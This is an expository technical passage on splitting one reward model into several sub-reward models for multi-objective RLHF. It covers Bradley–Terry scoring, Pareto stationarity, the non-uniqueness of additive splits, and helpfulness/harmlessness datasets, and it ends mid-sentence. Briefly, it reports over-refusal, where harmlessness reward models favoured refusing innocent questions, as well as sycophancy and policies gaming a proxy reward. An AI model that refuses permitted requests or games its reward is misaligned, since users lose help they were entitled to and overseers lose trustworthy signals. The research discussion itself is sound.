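# Splitting one reward model into several sub-reward models for multi-objective training on a single task

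## One reward, several qualities: the background

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model that only continues text to answer questions in a way people like. In basic RLHF, each response gets one score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

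People judge a response on more than one quality, though. An answer can be very helpful but somewhat dangerous, or perfectly safe but useless. Splitting a reward model means replacing its single score with several scores of the same response to the same prompt, one for each quality. One reason to do this is that some training methods compute a separate gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) for each of several goals, then look for a step that improves them all. A single score provides only one gradient.

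### From comparisons to a score, and from a score to a policy

The usual training data for a reward model are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. To get from pairs to scores, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing the strength of response y to prompt x as e raised to the power r(x, y) gives

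P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of one point then means a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. The function r is the reward model. In practice it is a language model with a small extra layer that maps the internal state at the last token to one number. Developers fit it by minimising, over all the pairs, the average of

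−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response that the labeller preferred and y⁻ the other one. If the preferred response is a point ahead, the loss is 0.31; if it is a point behind, 1.31.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing, so a score of 3 means little except that it is higher than a 2 for the same prompt. If someone adds the scores of two reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, their arbitrary zero points don't affect which response scores highest. The units are more of a problem, because the size of a point depends on how consistently the labellers chose on that quality, so a point of helpfulness may not be equivalent to a point of harmlessness.

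The language model in training goes by the name of policy, written π(y | x), because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training adjusts its parameters θ to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x comes from a set of prompts, y comes from the policy itself, and π₀ is the model as it stood at the start. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they drift apart. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy under enough pressure will end up producing text that scores well and that nobody would like. One can also put the penalty inside the reward: *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) describes training on r(x, y)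 minus β times the log-ratio for each response. The objective even has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives as

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by an exponential of that response's reward. No one can compute this directly over all possible responses, so training algorithms are needed.

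Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the policy and compares their reward with a prediction from a second network, the value function. The difference is the advantage, and its sign determines whether the tokens of the response become more or less likely. A clipping rule sets the gradient to zero for a token whose probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction.

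Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping and drops its value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither sampling nor a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for π* to express the reward as β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. It then substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the extra term cancels. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the result as a loss on the policy itself, which developers can minimise on preference pairs. Lambert finds that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several published comparisons but remains popular because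 it is much simpler to run.

### A trade-off inside one number

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a policy that accepts weights for different qualities as part of its prompt. One of their test questions is "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, the policy lists animals including deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, moose and bear. It replies "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question" when all the weight is on harmlessness.

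They give no scores for these two responses, so suppose that on a scale from 0 to 5 the list gets 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the refusal gets 0 and 5. (The 5 may be too high, since hunting is legal in many places and it is not clear whom the refusal protects.) A reward model that weighs the two qualities equally gives both responses 2.5. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, just as it would for two responses that are equally mediocre in every way. The single score doesn't show that each response is strong where the other is weak.

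A single score can still reward a good compromise once the policy has produced one. With both weights set to one half, the same policy lists much the same animals and adds that the user should check local laws and get the proper licences. If that response earns 4 and 3, its average is 3.5, and the single score correctly ranks it first. However, the score can't show what was wrong with the other two responses.

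Reward models trained for different qualities can disagree about which response is better. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models (up to 1.7 billion parameters) on helpfulness data, harmlessness data and a mixture of both. For one request involving an email, the harmlessness model scored a refusal higher, which they attribute to privacy, while the helpfulness and mixed models scored the informative response higher. Someone who saw only the mixed model's ranking could not tell that privacy had been an issue.

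The obvious remedy is to keep the scores apart. *Meta-Aligner* (2026), like Lee and colleagues, writes the reward as a vector,

r(x, y) = (r₁(x, y), …, rₘ(x, y)),

with one component for each dimension, that is, for each quality on which a response gets a score. Each component is a sub-reward model, which may be a network of its own or one output of a larger network. The expected value of a component under the policy, Jᵢ(θ) = E[rᵢ(x, y)], is the i-th objective. Most multi-objective training then goes straight back to one number by taking a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ, with weights that are not negative and add up to one. This step is scalarisation. It loses information, since many different vectors give the same sum, as the list and the refusal just did.

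### One task with several scores is not several tasks

Researchers have long trained single networks on several losses at once, mostly in multi-task learning, and several methods for combining gradients in language models come from that work. In multi-task training, each task has its own prompts and its own reward. One task might be mathematics problems with a program that checks the answers, and another might be story requests with a reward model for style. The i-th objective is then an average over prompts from the i-th task's dataset. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses a broadly similar set-up. Each objective has its own dataset, and training examples from that dataset go to an output layer reserved for that objective, on top of a network that all the objectives share.

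In the single-task case, there is one set of prompts, and every sub-reward model scores every response. The policy's answer to the hunting question is scored for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the question does not belong to a separate task for either.

The difference affects where conflicts come from. If two tasks have different prompts, a policy can in principle be excellent at both, because it can behave one way on mathematics and another way on stories. Conflict arises because the tasks compete for the same parameters, and a larger network may relieve it. When two scores apply to the same response, there may be no response that does well on both. Even a larger network cannot answer the hunting question with both a full list and a refusal. Some conflicts within a single task still come from competition for parameters, and it is not easy to tell the two kinds apart from the outside.

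For all this to make sense the sub-rewards need a shared domain. Let X be the set of training prompts and Y the set of responses that the policy can produce. The shared-domain condition has two parts:

- Every sub-reward model rᵢ returns a number for every prompt x in X and every response y in Y.
- For every such prompt and any two responses to it, rᵢ gives the higher score to the one that people judging dimension i alone would call better, and about equal scores where they would see no difference.

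The first part is easy, since a reward model returns a number for any text. Nearly all the difficulty is in the second. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of preference pairs that Anthropic released, has one part for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and a model trained on one part has seen no labels for the other part's prompts. Tanwar and Atanasova trained models on these parts, and one of their results shows what can go wrong. They tested the models on innocent questions that contain alarming words, where the right choice is to answer. The harmlessness models scored the answer above the refusal in only 5.76 per cent of cases. Neither response is harmful, so a model that measured only harm should have preferred the answer about half the time. These models seem to have learned something closer to a preference for refusals, which can be told apart from harmlessness on innocent prompts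 but not on dangerous ones.

Data fit the condition better when each pair of responses has several labels. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes this format, in which each example has a prompt, two responses, and a separate label for each objective indicating which response is preferable.

### Comparing policies on several scores

A single score can always order two policies, but several scores together may not. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, in various ways and scored the results for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table below shows four of their policies' scores on HH-RLHF. Safe RLHF, in the last row, maximises a helpfulness reward subject to a limit on a separately learned cost for harm.

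| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.75 | 5.25 | 5.50 |
| PPO for helpfulness alone | 9.44 | −5.02 | 2.21 |
| PPO for harmlessness alone | −2.53 | 13.07 | 5.27 |
| Safe RLHF | 7.62 | 5.70 | 6.66 |

Training for harmlessness alone lowered the starting model's helpfulness by 8.28 points and raised its harmlessness by 7.82, but the average barely changed.

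One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Safe RLHF dominates the starting model, scoring 7.62 to 5.75 on one objective and 5.70 to 5.25 on the other. In every other pair in the table, neither policy dominates, because each is better on one objective and worse on the other.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no achievable policy dominates it, and the set of all such policies is the Pareto front. Achievable policies include many that are not in the table above. No policy in the table dominates Safe RLHF, but Safe RLHF is not Pareto optimal, because Li and colleagues also trained policies that beat it on both scores.

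Training methods can't search every policy a network could represent, so they aim for a property that is weaker than Pareto optimality but can be checked locally. A policy with parameters θ is Pareto stationary if no small step improves every objective at once. Formally, no direction d makes the inner product ∇Jᵢ(θ) · d positive for all i. Every Pareto optimal policy is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto stationary policy may not be Pareto optimal, just as a point where a function's gradient is zero may not be its maximum.

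For example, a model with two parameters might have gradients ∇J₁ = (4, 1) and ∇J₂ = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −3, so they conflict, and a small step along ∇J₁ lowers J₂. The point is still not Pareto stationary, because a step in the direction (0, 1) raises both objectives at a rate of 1. If ∇J₂ were (−8, −2) instead, it would point opposite to ∇J₁. Any small step that raised one objective would then lower the other, so the point would be Pareto stationary.

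Suppose that the only reward is the average of the two. Its gradient in the first case is the average of the two gradients, (1.5, 1), and a step in that direction raises J₁ but lowers J₂. The direction (0, 1) would raise both, but a method can't identify it from the averaged gradient alone. It is easy to find from the two separate gradients, and the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds a direction that improves both rewards whenever one exists. Someone who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer (0, 1), though, because the average rises by about 1.8 per unit of step length along its own gradient and by only 1 along (0, 1).

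Splitting the score supplies more gradients than a single score does. It is much less clear whether those gradients differ enough to be useful, and whether a policy trained with them ends up better than one trained on a well-chosen weighted sum.

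## When a single score can be split, and why the split is not unique

A reward model r splits additively into m parts if, for every prompt x and response y,

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₘrₘ(x, y),

where the weights are positive, add up to one, and stay the same for all prompts and responses. Every reward model has such a split, because setting each part equal to r already works. From one split it is easy to make others. Take any function h of the prompt and response, then replace r₁ with r₁ + h/w₁ and r₂ with r₂ − h/w₂. This adds h to the total and takes it away again. Each choice of h gives a different split, so there are infinitely many, and most of them mean nothing. If h were the number of commas in the response, both sub-rewards would depend on commas and the total would be exactly as before.

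The choice of h can also create or remove a conflict. In the hunting example, the list of animals scored 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, the refusal scored 0 and 5, and equal weights gave each a total of 2.5. Two other splits give the same totals. One gives the list 6 and −1 and the refusal −2 and 7, which looks like a much sharper disagreement. The other gives both responses 2.5 on both parts, so there is no disagreement.

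### What overall preferences determine

Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula turns the chance p that people prefer y₁ to y₂ back into a difference in score:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Enough comparisons determine the score of every response to a prompt relative to one reference response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, proves that a constant for each prompt remains unknown.

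Extra data can determine the constant. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds labels saying whether a single response is better than each of two fixed standards. Comparisons between responses to different prompts could also help, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model allows them. But these data concern only the total score, and no number of overall comparisons can show how it divides between parts. For example, if people prefer one response 73 per cent of the time, its total score leads by one point. With two equally weighted parts, the leads on the parts could be 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 10 and −8.

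Even the total reward is determined only under favourable conditions. The data must link the responses through a chain of comparisons, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes. People's choices must also fit the Bradley–Terry model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if they don't, for instance because people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses the developers sampled. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers labellers who pay more attention to some pairs than others and make a default choice when they aren't paying attention. If attention and defaults can vary freely between pairs, any reward fits the data.

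Letting labellers say that two options are hard to compare might reveal more. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) studies this possibility mathematically. Labellers can say that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or they are incomparable. In the paper's model, clear preferences depend on the sum of the differences across all objectives, while "incomparable" becomes more likely as those differences become more spread out.

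With two objectives, the fourth label lets the data determine both, except for which is which and how far apart they are. For example, utilities of 4 and 1 produce the same labels as utilities of 5.5 and −0.5, which have the same sum and twice the gap, if labellers in the second case are half as sensitive to conflict. With three or more objectives, infinitely many splits again fit the data. Leads of (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1), for instance, produce the same labels because they have the same sum and spread. Redefining each objective as a mixture of all three turns the first into the second, and no comparison would reveal the change. These results assume that utilities are linear in known features and that labellers behave as the model describes. Ordinary preference data lack the fourth label and so contain even less information.

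### Where a meaningful split can come from

Overall preferences don't determine the parts of a reward, so a developer needs more data or further assumptions. The most direct source is a separate rating of each response on each dimension. A developer can also assume that the reward has a certain structure. For example, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the score from internal features of a language model, only a few of which are active at a time. This avoids the need to rate every dimension, but the features may not correspond to qualities that anyone had in mind.

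Written definitions are a third source. In *QA-LIGN* (2025), a language model turns a set of principles into a checklist, and the answers give a separate signal for each principle. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) does something similar on a larger scale, using a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and guidance for the grader.

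The items were meant to cover a broad range of behaviour, because changing the weight on one behaviour may otherwise shift others that nobody is scoring. Each item also had to capture a single behaviour, have a score that rose consistently with the amount of that behaviour, and be clear enough for a grader to score. These requirements rule out some natural scales. A scale from "too harsh" to "too soft" has its best point in the middle, so harshness and softness were separate items.

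Gaebler and colleagues estimated the weights last. They kept 89 items that varied enough in their experiments, had a language model score candidate responses on each item and rank them overall, and fitted a weighted sum of the item scores to the rankings. Overall rankings are enough to estimate the weights because the item scores are already known, but if two items always rise and fall together, the rankings determine only their combined effect. For two of the three models in the study, the weighted sum agreed with established reward models on helpfulness and harmfulness about as well as those reward models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower elsewhere. The same language model supplied both the item scores and the rankings, so the fit doesn't show that either matches human judgement.

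### Early reward decomposition

Reward splitting is older than RLHF. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent from several subagents, each with its own reward. For every available action, each subagent reports a Q-value, its estimate of the total future reward from that action. A central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum of Q-values.

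Whether this works depends on how the subagents estimate future reward. Russell and Zimdars found that the agent as a whole becomes optimal if each subagent uses Sarsa, which estimates values under the behaviour the agent actually follows. The agent is suboptimal if the subagents use Q-learning, because each then estimates values as if it would make all later choices itself.

For example, suppose one action leads to a fork where the agent can collect 1 point for the first subagent or 1 point for the second, but not both. Another action gives each of them 0.6 points immediately. With Q-learning, each subagent values the fork at 1, so the fork's total of 2 exceeds the other action's 1.2, even though the agent can collect only 1 point there. Multi-objective training of a language model usually avoids this mistake because it averages every sub-reward over responses from the same policy.

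van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used a split to make learning easier. They gave one neural network several outputs, each of which estimated the value of one part of the reward. In one test, an agent had to collect five fruits on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations. Splitting the reward into one part per location clearly beat a standard method using the same network. They noted that a reward has "infinitely many different decompositions" and chose theirs from knowledge of the game, so that each part depended on only a few features. The benefit came from values that were easier to estimate, and the agent's task was still to maximise the total.

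Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, tried to find a good split automatically. They began with two useless ones. If R is the reward and there are n parts, each part can be R/n, or one part can be R and the rest zero. To avoid these, they asked that the best policy for one part should collect little of the others, and that every part should be worth something. Write Uᵢ(πⱼ) for the amount of reward i that the best policy for reward j collects. Their method maximises

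Σᵢ Uᵢ(πᵢ) − Σᵢ≠ⱼ Uᵢ(πⱼ),

averaged over starting points. If two parts are each R/2, the same policy is best for both, the two sums are equal, and the score is zero. If each part covers a different reward and pursuing one collects none of the other, the second sum vanishes and the score is high.

On a small grid with a reward in each corner, the method could assign each corner to its own part. But it sometimes failed early in training, and in one run it put all four rewards in a single part. Grimm and Singh made such failures much rarer by giving more weight to whichever part was closest to becoming worthless.

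Their method needs an environment that can return to any chosen state. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement. Its network predicts a probability distribution for each part's future reward and combines these into a distribution for the total. An extra term in the training objective pushes the parts to favour different actions, so that the split doesn't collapse into "0-1 or half-half", where one part gets all the reward or both get equal shares. In the submarine game Seaquest, one part came to track rescuing divers and refilling oxygen, and the other tracked shooting sharks. The method beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on the six Atari games the researchers chose, with three runs per game. But training used only the total reward. Lin and colleagues describe the sub-rewards as "arbitrary", and they could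 name the parts only after watching the agent play.

Neither criterion seems likely to recover helpfulness and harmlessness as separate rewards. Sharks and divers are in different places, so a submarine pursuing one often misses the other. But a good answer to most questions is both helpful and harmless, which would lower the split's score under Grimm and Singh's formula.

### Why splitting leaves an ordinary gradient unchanged

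Suppose now that someone has a meaningful split. The expected total reward is

J(θ) = E[w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ] = w₁J₁(θ) + … + wₘJₘ(θ),

because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Differentiating both sides gives

∇J(θ) = w₁∇J₁(θ) + … + wₘ∇Jₘ(θ).

The weighted sum of the objectives' gradients is therefore the gradient of the total. The same holds for estimates from a batch of responses. A basic policy-gradient method multiplies each response's score by the gradient of its log-probability, and summing before or after that multiplication gives the same result. The penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't depend on the rewards, so one can subtract its gradient once at the end.

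The gradients in the earlier example, (4, 1) and (−1, 1), combine to (1.5, 1) with equal weights. Another split of the same total could have gradients (6.5, 1) and (−3.5, 1), which conflict far more, and the trivial split has (1.5, 1) twice, with no conflict. Ordinary training on the weighted sum takes the same step in all three cases. A split can change the step only if the gradients are combined with something other than fixed weights. MGDA chooses its weights based on the gradients, so its direction depends on the split. Normalising each reward separately before adding also breaks the identity between the weighted sum and the original score.

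Splitting can still help indirectly, as it did in the fruit game, by making values easier to estimate. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a method that trains a separate value estimate for each part of a robot's reward, computes a gradient for each part, and adds the gradients together. If the estimates were exact and the weights fixed, the sum would be the ordinary gradient.

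The identity also helps check claims about split rewards. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. It argues that a scalar reward may score a sycophantic answer and an honest one about equally, which leaves nothing to learn from, while a decomposed reward scores them differently. That may well be right, but the method sums its components before training, so a single reward model that returned the same total would give the same gradient. The improvement must come from scoring things that the old reward missed.

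### Judgements that no fixed weighted sum describes

So far we have assumed that the total is a weighted sum. People's judgements may not have that form, most simply because the importance of a quality depends on the question. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and a more guarded answer scores 3 and 4. For a question about removing a stain, people might put a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, which gives the first answer 4.6 and the second 3.2. For a question about a drug dose, they might use 0.2, which gives 3.4 and 3.8. No fixed weight can reproduce both preferences, because the first answer wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is above one third and the second wins whenever it is below.

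*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about animals, for which food is worth more when they are hungry. The reward model ArmoRM solves the problem by letting the weights depend on the prompt. Each response still gets a single score, and the gradient identity still holds if the weights go inside the average over prompts.

Harmlessness may also work as a threshold. For example, a question about removing a wasps' nest might get three answers: a cautious one that scores 3 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, a practical one that scores 4 and 3, and a reckless one that scores 5 and 2. Someone who requires a harmlessness of at least 3 and otherwise cares only about helpfulness would rank the practical answer first, the cautious one second and the reckless one last. A weighted sum puts the practical answer above the cautious one only if a point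 of helpfulness is worth more than two points of harmlessness. It puts the practical answer above the reckless one only if a point of harmlessness is worth more than a point of helpfulness, and both conditions can't be true. Vamplew and colleagues describe the general problem that no linear weighting favours a solution in a concave part of the Pareto front.

Keeping the scores separate doesn't solve this if the objectives are averages. A policy that gives the cautious answer half the time and the reckless answer the other half averages 4 for helpfulness and 3.5 for harmlessness. On these averages it dominates a policy that always gives the practical answer, even though half of the mixed policy's answers are unacceptable. Applying the threshold to each response does solve the problem. For example, the reward could be helpfulness, minus 10 whenever harmlessness is below 3. The three answers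 then score 3, 4 and −5, which ranks them correctly, and the mixed policy averages −1. This reward is also a single number, but it is not a weighted sum of the two scores.

Strict priority is harder to express as a single score. Suppose that harmlessness always comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties. An answer that scores 3.1 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness must then beat one that scores 3.0 and 5. A weighted sum ranks them this way only if harmlessness has more than 50 times the weight of helpfulness. If the gap in harmlessness were 0.01, the ratio would have to exceed 500, and since gaps can be arbitrarily small, no ratio is large enough. When both scores can take any value in a range, no scalar function of them, linear or not, can reproduce this order. If both are whole numbers from 0 to 5, however, six times harmlessness plus helpfulness gives the right order.

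Developers often give one objective only approximate priority over another. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, scores the final answer from 0 to 1 and adds a bonus of at most 0.25 for progress in finding evidence. A fully correct answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one, but the bonus can reverse the order when answer scores are closer. For example, an answer that scores 0.5 with the full bonus gets 0.75 and beats one that scores 0.6 with no bonus. Before training, the researchers checked several bonus sizes for such reversals on 2,617 pairs of saved attempts.

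### Whether a single number is enough

These examples bear on a wider dispute in reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They define reward as a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They consider multi-objective learning a specialised formulation, and say that solutions to special cases don't usually generalise.

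The best example in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from a reward for winning. Earlier research on Go had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had great trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of them together from one goal. Splitting a reward brings back the problem of combining the parts.

Vamplew and colleagues reply to Silver and colleagues that vector rewards, not scalar ones, are the general case, since a single reward is just a vector with one component. Besides the trouble with concave fronts and strict priorities, they argue that an agent with separate rewards can adapt quickly when priorities change, because it can learn about goals it isn't currently pursuing. They also think people will find it easier to specify several rewards than one number that captures everything, and easier to work out what went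 wrong. They raise a safety concern too. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that becomes highly capable because it is rewarded for every round pebble it collects, which Vamplew and colleagues liken to the classic story of a machine that consumes the world's resources to make paperclips. They concede that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation and acquiring knowledge.

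The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask which abilities could emerge from maximising some reward, which they distinguish from Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis that a single reward can express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) works out the conditions under which Sutton's claim holds, without affirming or rejecting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that accepting the claim would rule out incomparable goals, where neither of two outcomes is better and they are not equally good either, and incommensurable goals, which have no rate of exchange between them.

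Once a developer has decided how to rank a language model's responses on a single task, one number can usually express the ranking, though it may need prompt-dependent weights or a threshold. The case against a scalar reward is therefore weaker here than the title of Vamplew and colleagues' paper suggests. The stronger argument for splitting the score is that developers often haven't decided on a ranking, or will change their minds. With separate scores, they can change the weights and retrain, as Gaebler and colleagues did for selected items. More weight on fulfilling requests made all three of their models more helpful and more harmful, while changing the weights on political argument had little effect on harmfulness. Each time, they used a single weighted sum to choose the responses for training.

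## Rating the same responses on every dimension

The shared-domain condition applies to the data as well as the models. A sub-reward model learns from ratings collected in advance, but it must score whatever the policy writes during the policy's training. If the training prompts include recipes, tax questions and requests for weapons, the helpfulness and harmlessness models must both be accurate on all of them, including the harmlessness of recipes and the helpfulness of responses about weapons. As the policy trains, its responses also become less like the ones the raters saw.

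The obvious way to meet the condition is to collect several responses to each of a wide range of prompts and rate every response on every dimension. The datasets researchers use most do this only partly.

### Four datasets

For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation with a language model. In some, they asked for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In others, they tried to provoke harmful responses and marked which of the two was more harmful. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, instead collected two labels for each pair of responses, one for the more helpful response and one for the less harmful. UltraFeedback and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 contain numerical ratings of each response.

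| Dataset | Approximate size | Labels | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 170,000 pairs | One choice per pair, for helpfulness or for harmlessness | Crowdworkers |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Over 80,000 pairs | Two choices per pair, for helpfulness and for harmlessness | People, assisted by a language model |
| UltraFeedback | 64,000 prompts with four responses each | Ratings from 1 to 5 for instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness | GPT-4 |
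| HelpSteer2 | 10,000 prompts with two responses each | Ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity | People, at least three per response |

HH-RLHF does worst on the shared-domain test because none of its pairs has both labels. PKU-SafeRLHF gives each pair both labels, and the two can favour different responses, but its prompts concentrate on risky subjects, so a model trained on it gets many examples about poisons and few about recipes. UltraFeedback has a broad range of prompts but no rating for harmlessness. All its ratings come from a single model, which may be one reason the ratings on different dimensions tend to rise and fall together.

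HelpSteer2 has human ratings but also lacks a harmlessness scale. On two of its five scales, complexity and verbosity, neither high nor low scores are always better, since a longer answer sometimes improves a response and sometimes makes it worse. A developer would have to choose a target level before using either scale as an objective.

So none of the four has human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness for both ordinary and dangerous prompts. A common workaround is to train a harmlessness model on one dataset and a helpfulness model on another, then score every response with both models.

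### Scoring prompts outside the training data

Suppose a harmlessness model was trained only on dangerous prompts, and a user asks the policy, "How long should I roast a chicken?" One response gives a time, and another apologises and declines to answer. Neither is harmful, so the two should get about the same harmlessness score.

The training loss doesn't ensure this, because it averages over dangerous prompts only. For example, a harmlessness model r₂ that is accurate everywhere has the same training loss as r₂ + b, where b is zero on dangerous prompts and adds three points to any refusal of an ordinary question. A network may end up closer to either one, depending on how it generalises. Tanwar and Atanasova's result on innocent questions with alarming words suggests that it can end up closer to r₂ + b.

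The error then looks like a conflict between objectives. The helpfulness model scores the roasting time higher and the harmlessness model scores the refusal higher, so their gradients may conflict on a question where the two qualities don't compete. A weighted sum gives up some helpfulness without improving harmlessness. A method that requires every objective to improve might do even worse, since it will avoid any step that lowers the faulty score.

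The remedy is to add ordinary prompts to the harmlessness data, but the correct label for most of them is a tie, and the usual training methods do not use ties.

### Dimensions that don't apply or can't improve

Honesty has the same problem as harmlessness, since it is hard to say which of two limericks is more honest. In *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) fine-tuned small language models on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o compare their responses with the best-rated response to each test prompt. For Gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters, about 47 per cent of the honesty comparisons were ties, compared with 10 per cent for truthfulness, 6 for helpfulness and 3 for instruction following. Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest that honesty is effectively yes-or-no, and that many creative prompts involve no factual claims to check.

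The prompts can't explain all of the ties. On the same prompts, only about 23 per cent of the honesty comparisons were ties for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model. A prompt that leaves no room for dishonesty should produce a tie whichever model answers it, so such prompts probably account for at most half of the 47 per cent. In the remaining ties, the larger model's response was presumably just as honest as the best-rated one. These ties come from the final evaluation, not from UltraFeedback's ratings, but they show how often two responses may not differ on a dimension.

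A dimension can also apply to the responses but have no room to improve. One of the rewards in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) was for conciseness, and it started at its maximum of 1.0, so training could only lower it. If every response the policy produces gets the maximum score, the objective's gradient is zero. In GRPO, for example, each response's score equals the group's mean, so its advantage is zero.

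When one objective is already at its maximum before training, no step can improve it, so the policy already counts as Pareto stationary, however unhelpful it is. Dropping the saturated dimension solves this but leaves nothing to stop that quality from getting worse. It may be better to treat that dimension as a constraint, as Safe RLHF does with harm.

### From ratings to pairs

DPO and Bradley–Terry reward models need preference pairs, so developers who have ratings must convert them into pairs. Vári-Kakas and colleagues did this for each of UltraFeedback's four dimensions. Each prompt has four responses, which make six possible pairs. For each dimension, the researchers kept the pairs whose ratings differed. Suppose the ratings for one prompt are as follows.

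| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 7 |

For helpfulness, only B and C tie, which leaves five pairs. For honesty, B, C and D all tie, which leaves three pairs, and A loses all three. Keeping the two sets separate preserves the fact that A was the most helpful response but the least honest. A developer who added the ratings first would also get five pairs, but B and C would rank ahead of A, and the pairs would no longer show that A was the most helpful.

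Converting the scores into pairs discards the size of the gaps between them. A leads B by one point on helpfulness and D by three, yet both comparisons get the same kind of label. The pairs also omit the overall level of the scores, so four excellent responses and four poor ones can produce identical labels. Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the size of the gaps may waste useful information, and suggest that future methods could use the raw scores.

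Losing tied pairs matters more for the shared domain. If all four responses to a limerick prompt have the same honesty rating, that prompt produces no honesty pairs. The honesty and helpfulness objectives then average over different sets of prompts, much as in multi-task training, even though the raters scored every response on both. The sets also differ in size. Vári-Kakas and colleagues repeated examples from the smaller ones so that every training step had some data for each dimension, which gives extra influence to the prompts where ratings on that dimension varied.

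Worse, a reward model that never sees a tie has no way to learn when two scores should be equal. One could keep the ties and train on them with the loss

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

where d is the difference between the two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a pair that people would split evenly. It is smallest at d = 0, where it equals 0.69, and it rises to 0.81 when the scores are a point apart. On the chicken question it would push the harmlessness scores of the answer and the refusal together.

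### Keeping only the pairs that agree

Another way to handle conflicting labels is to avoid training on them. In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a pair reward-consistent if the preferred response scores higher on every dimension. In 2026 they published an expanded version of the study, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*.

It is easy to see why such pairs avoid conflict in DPO. For a single pair, a small training step moves the parameters along

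v = ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x),

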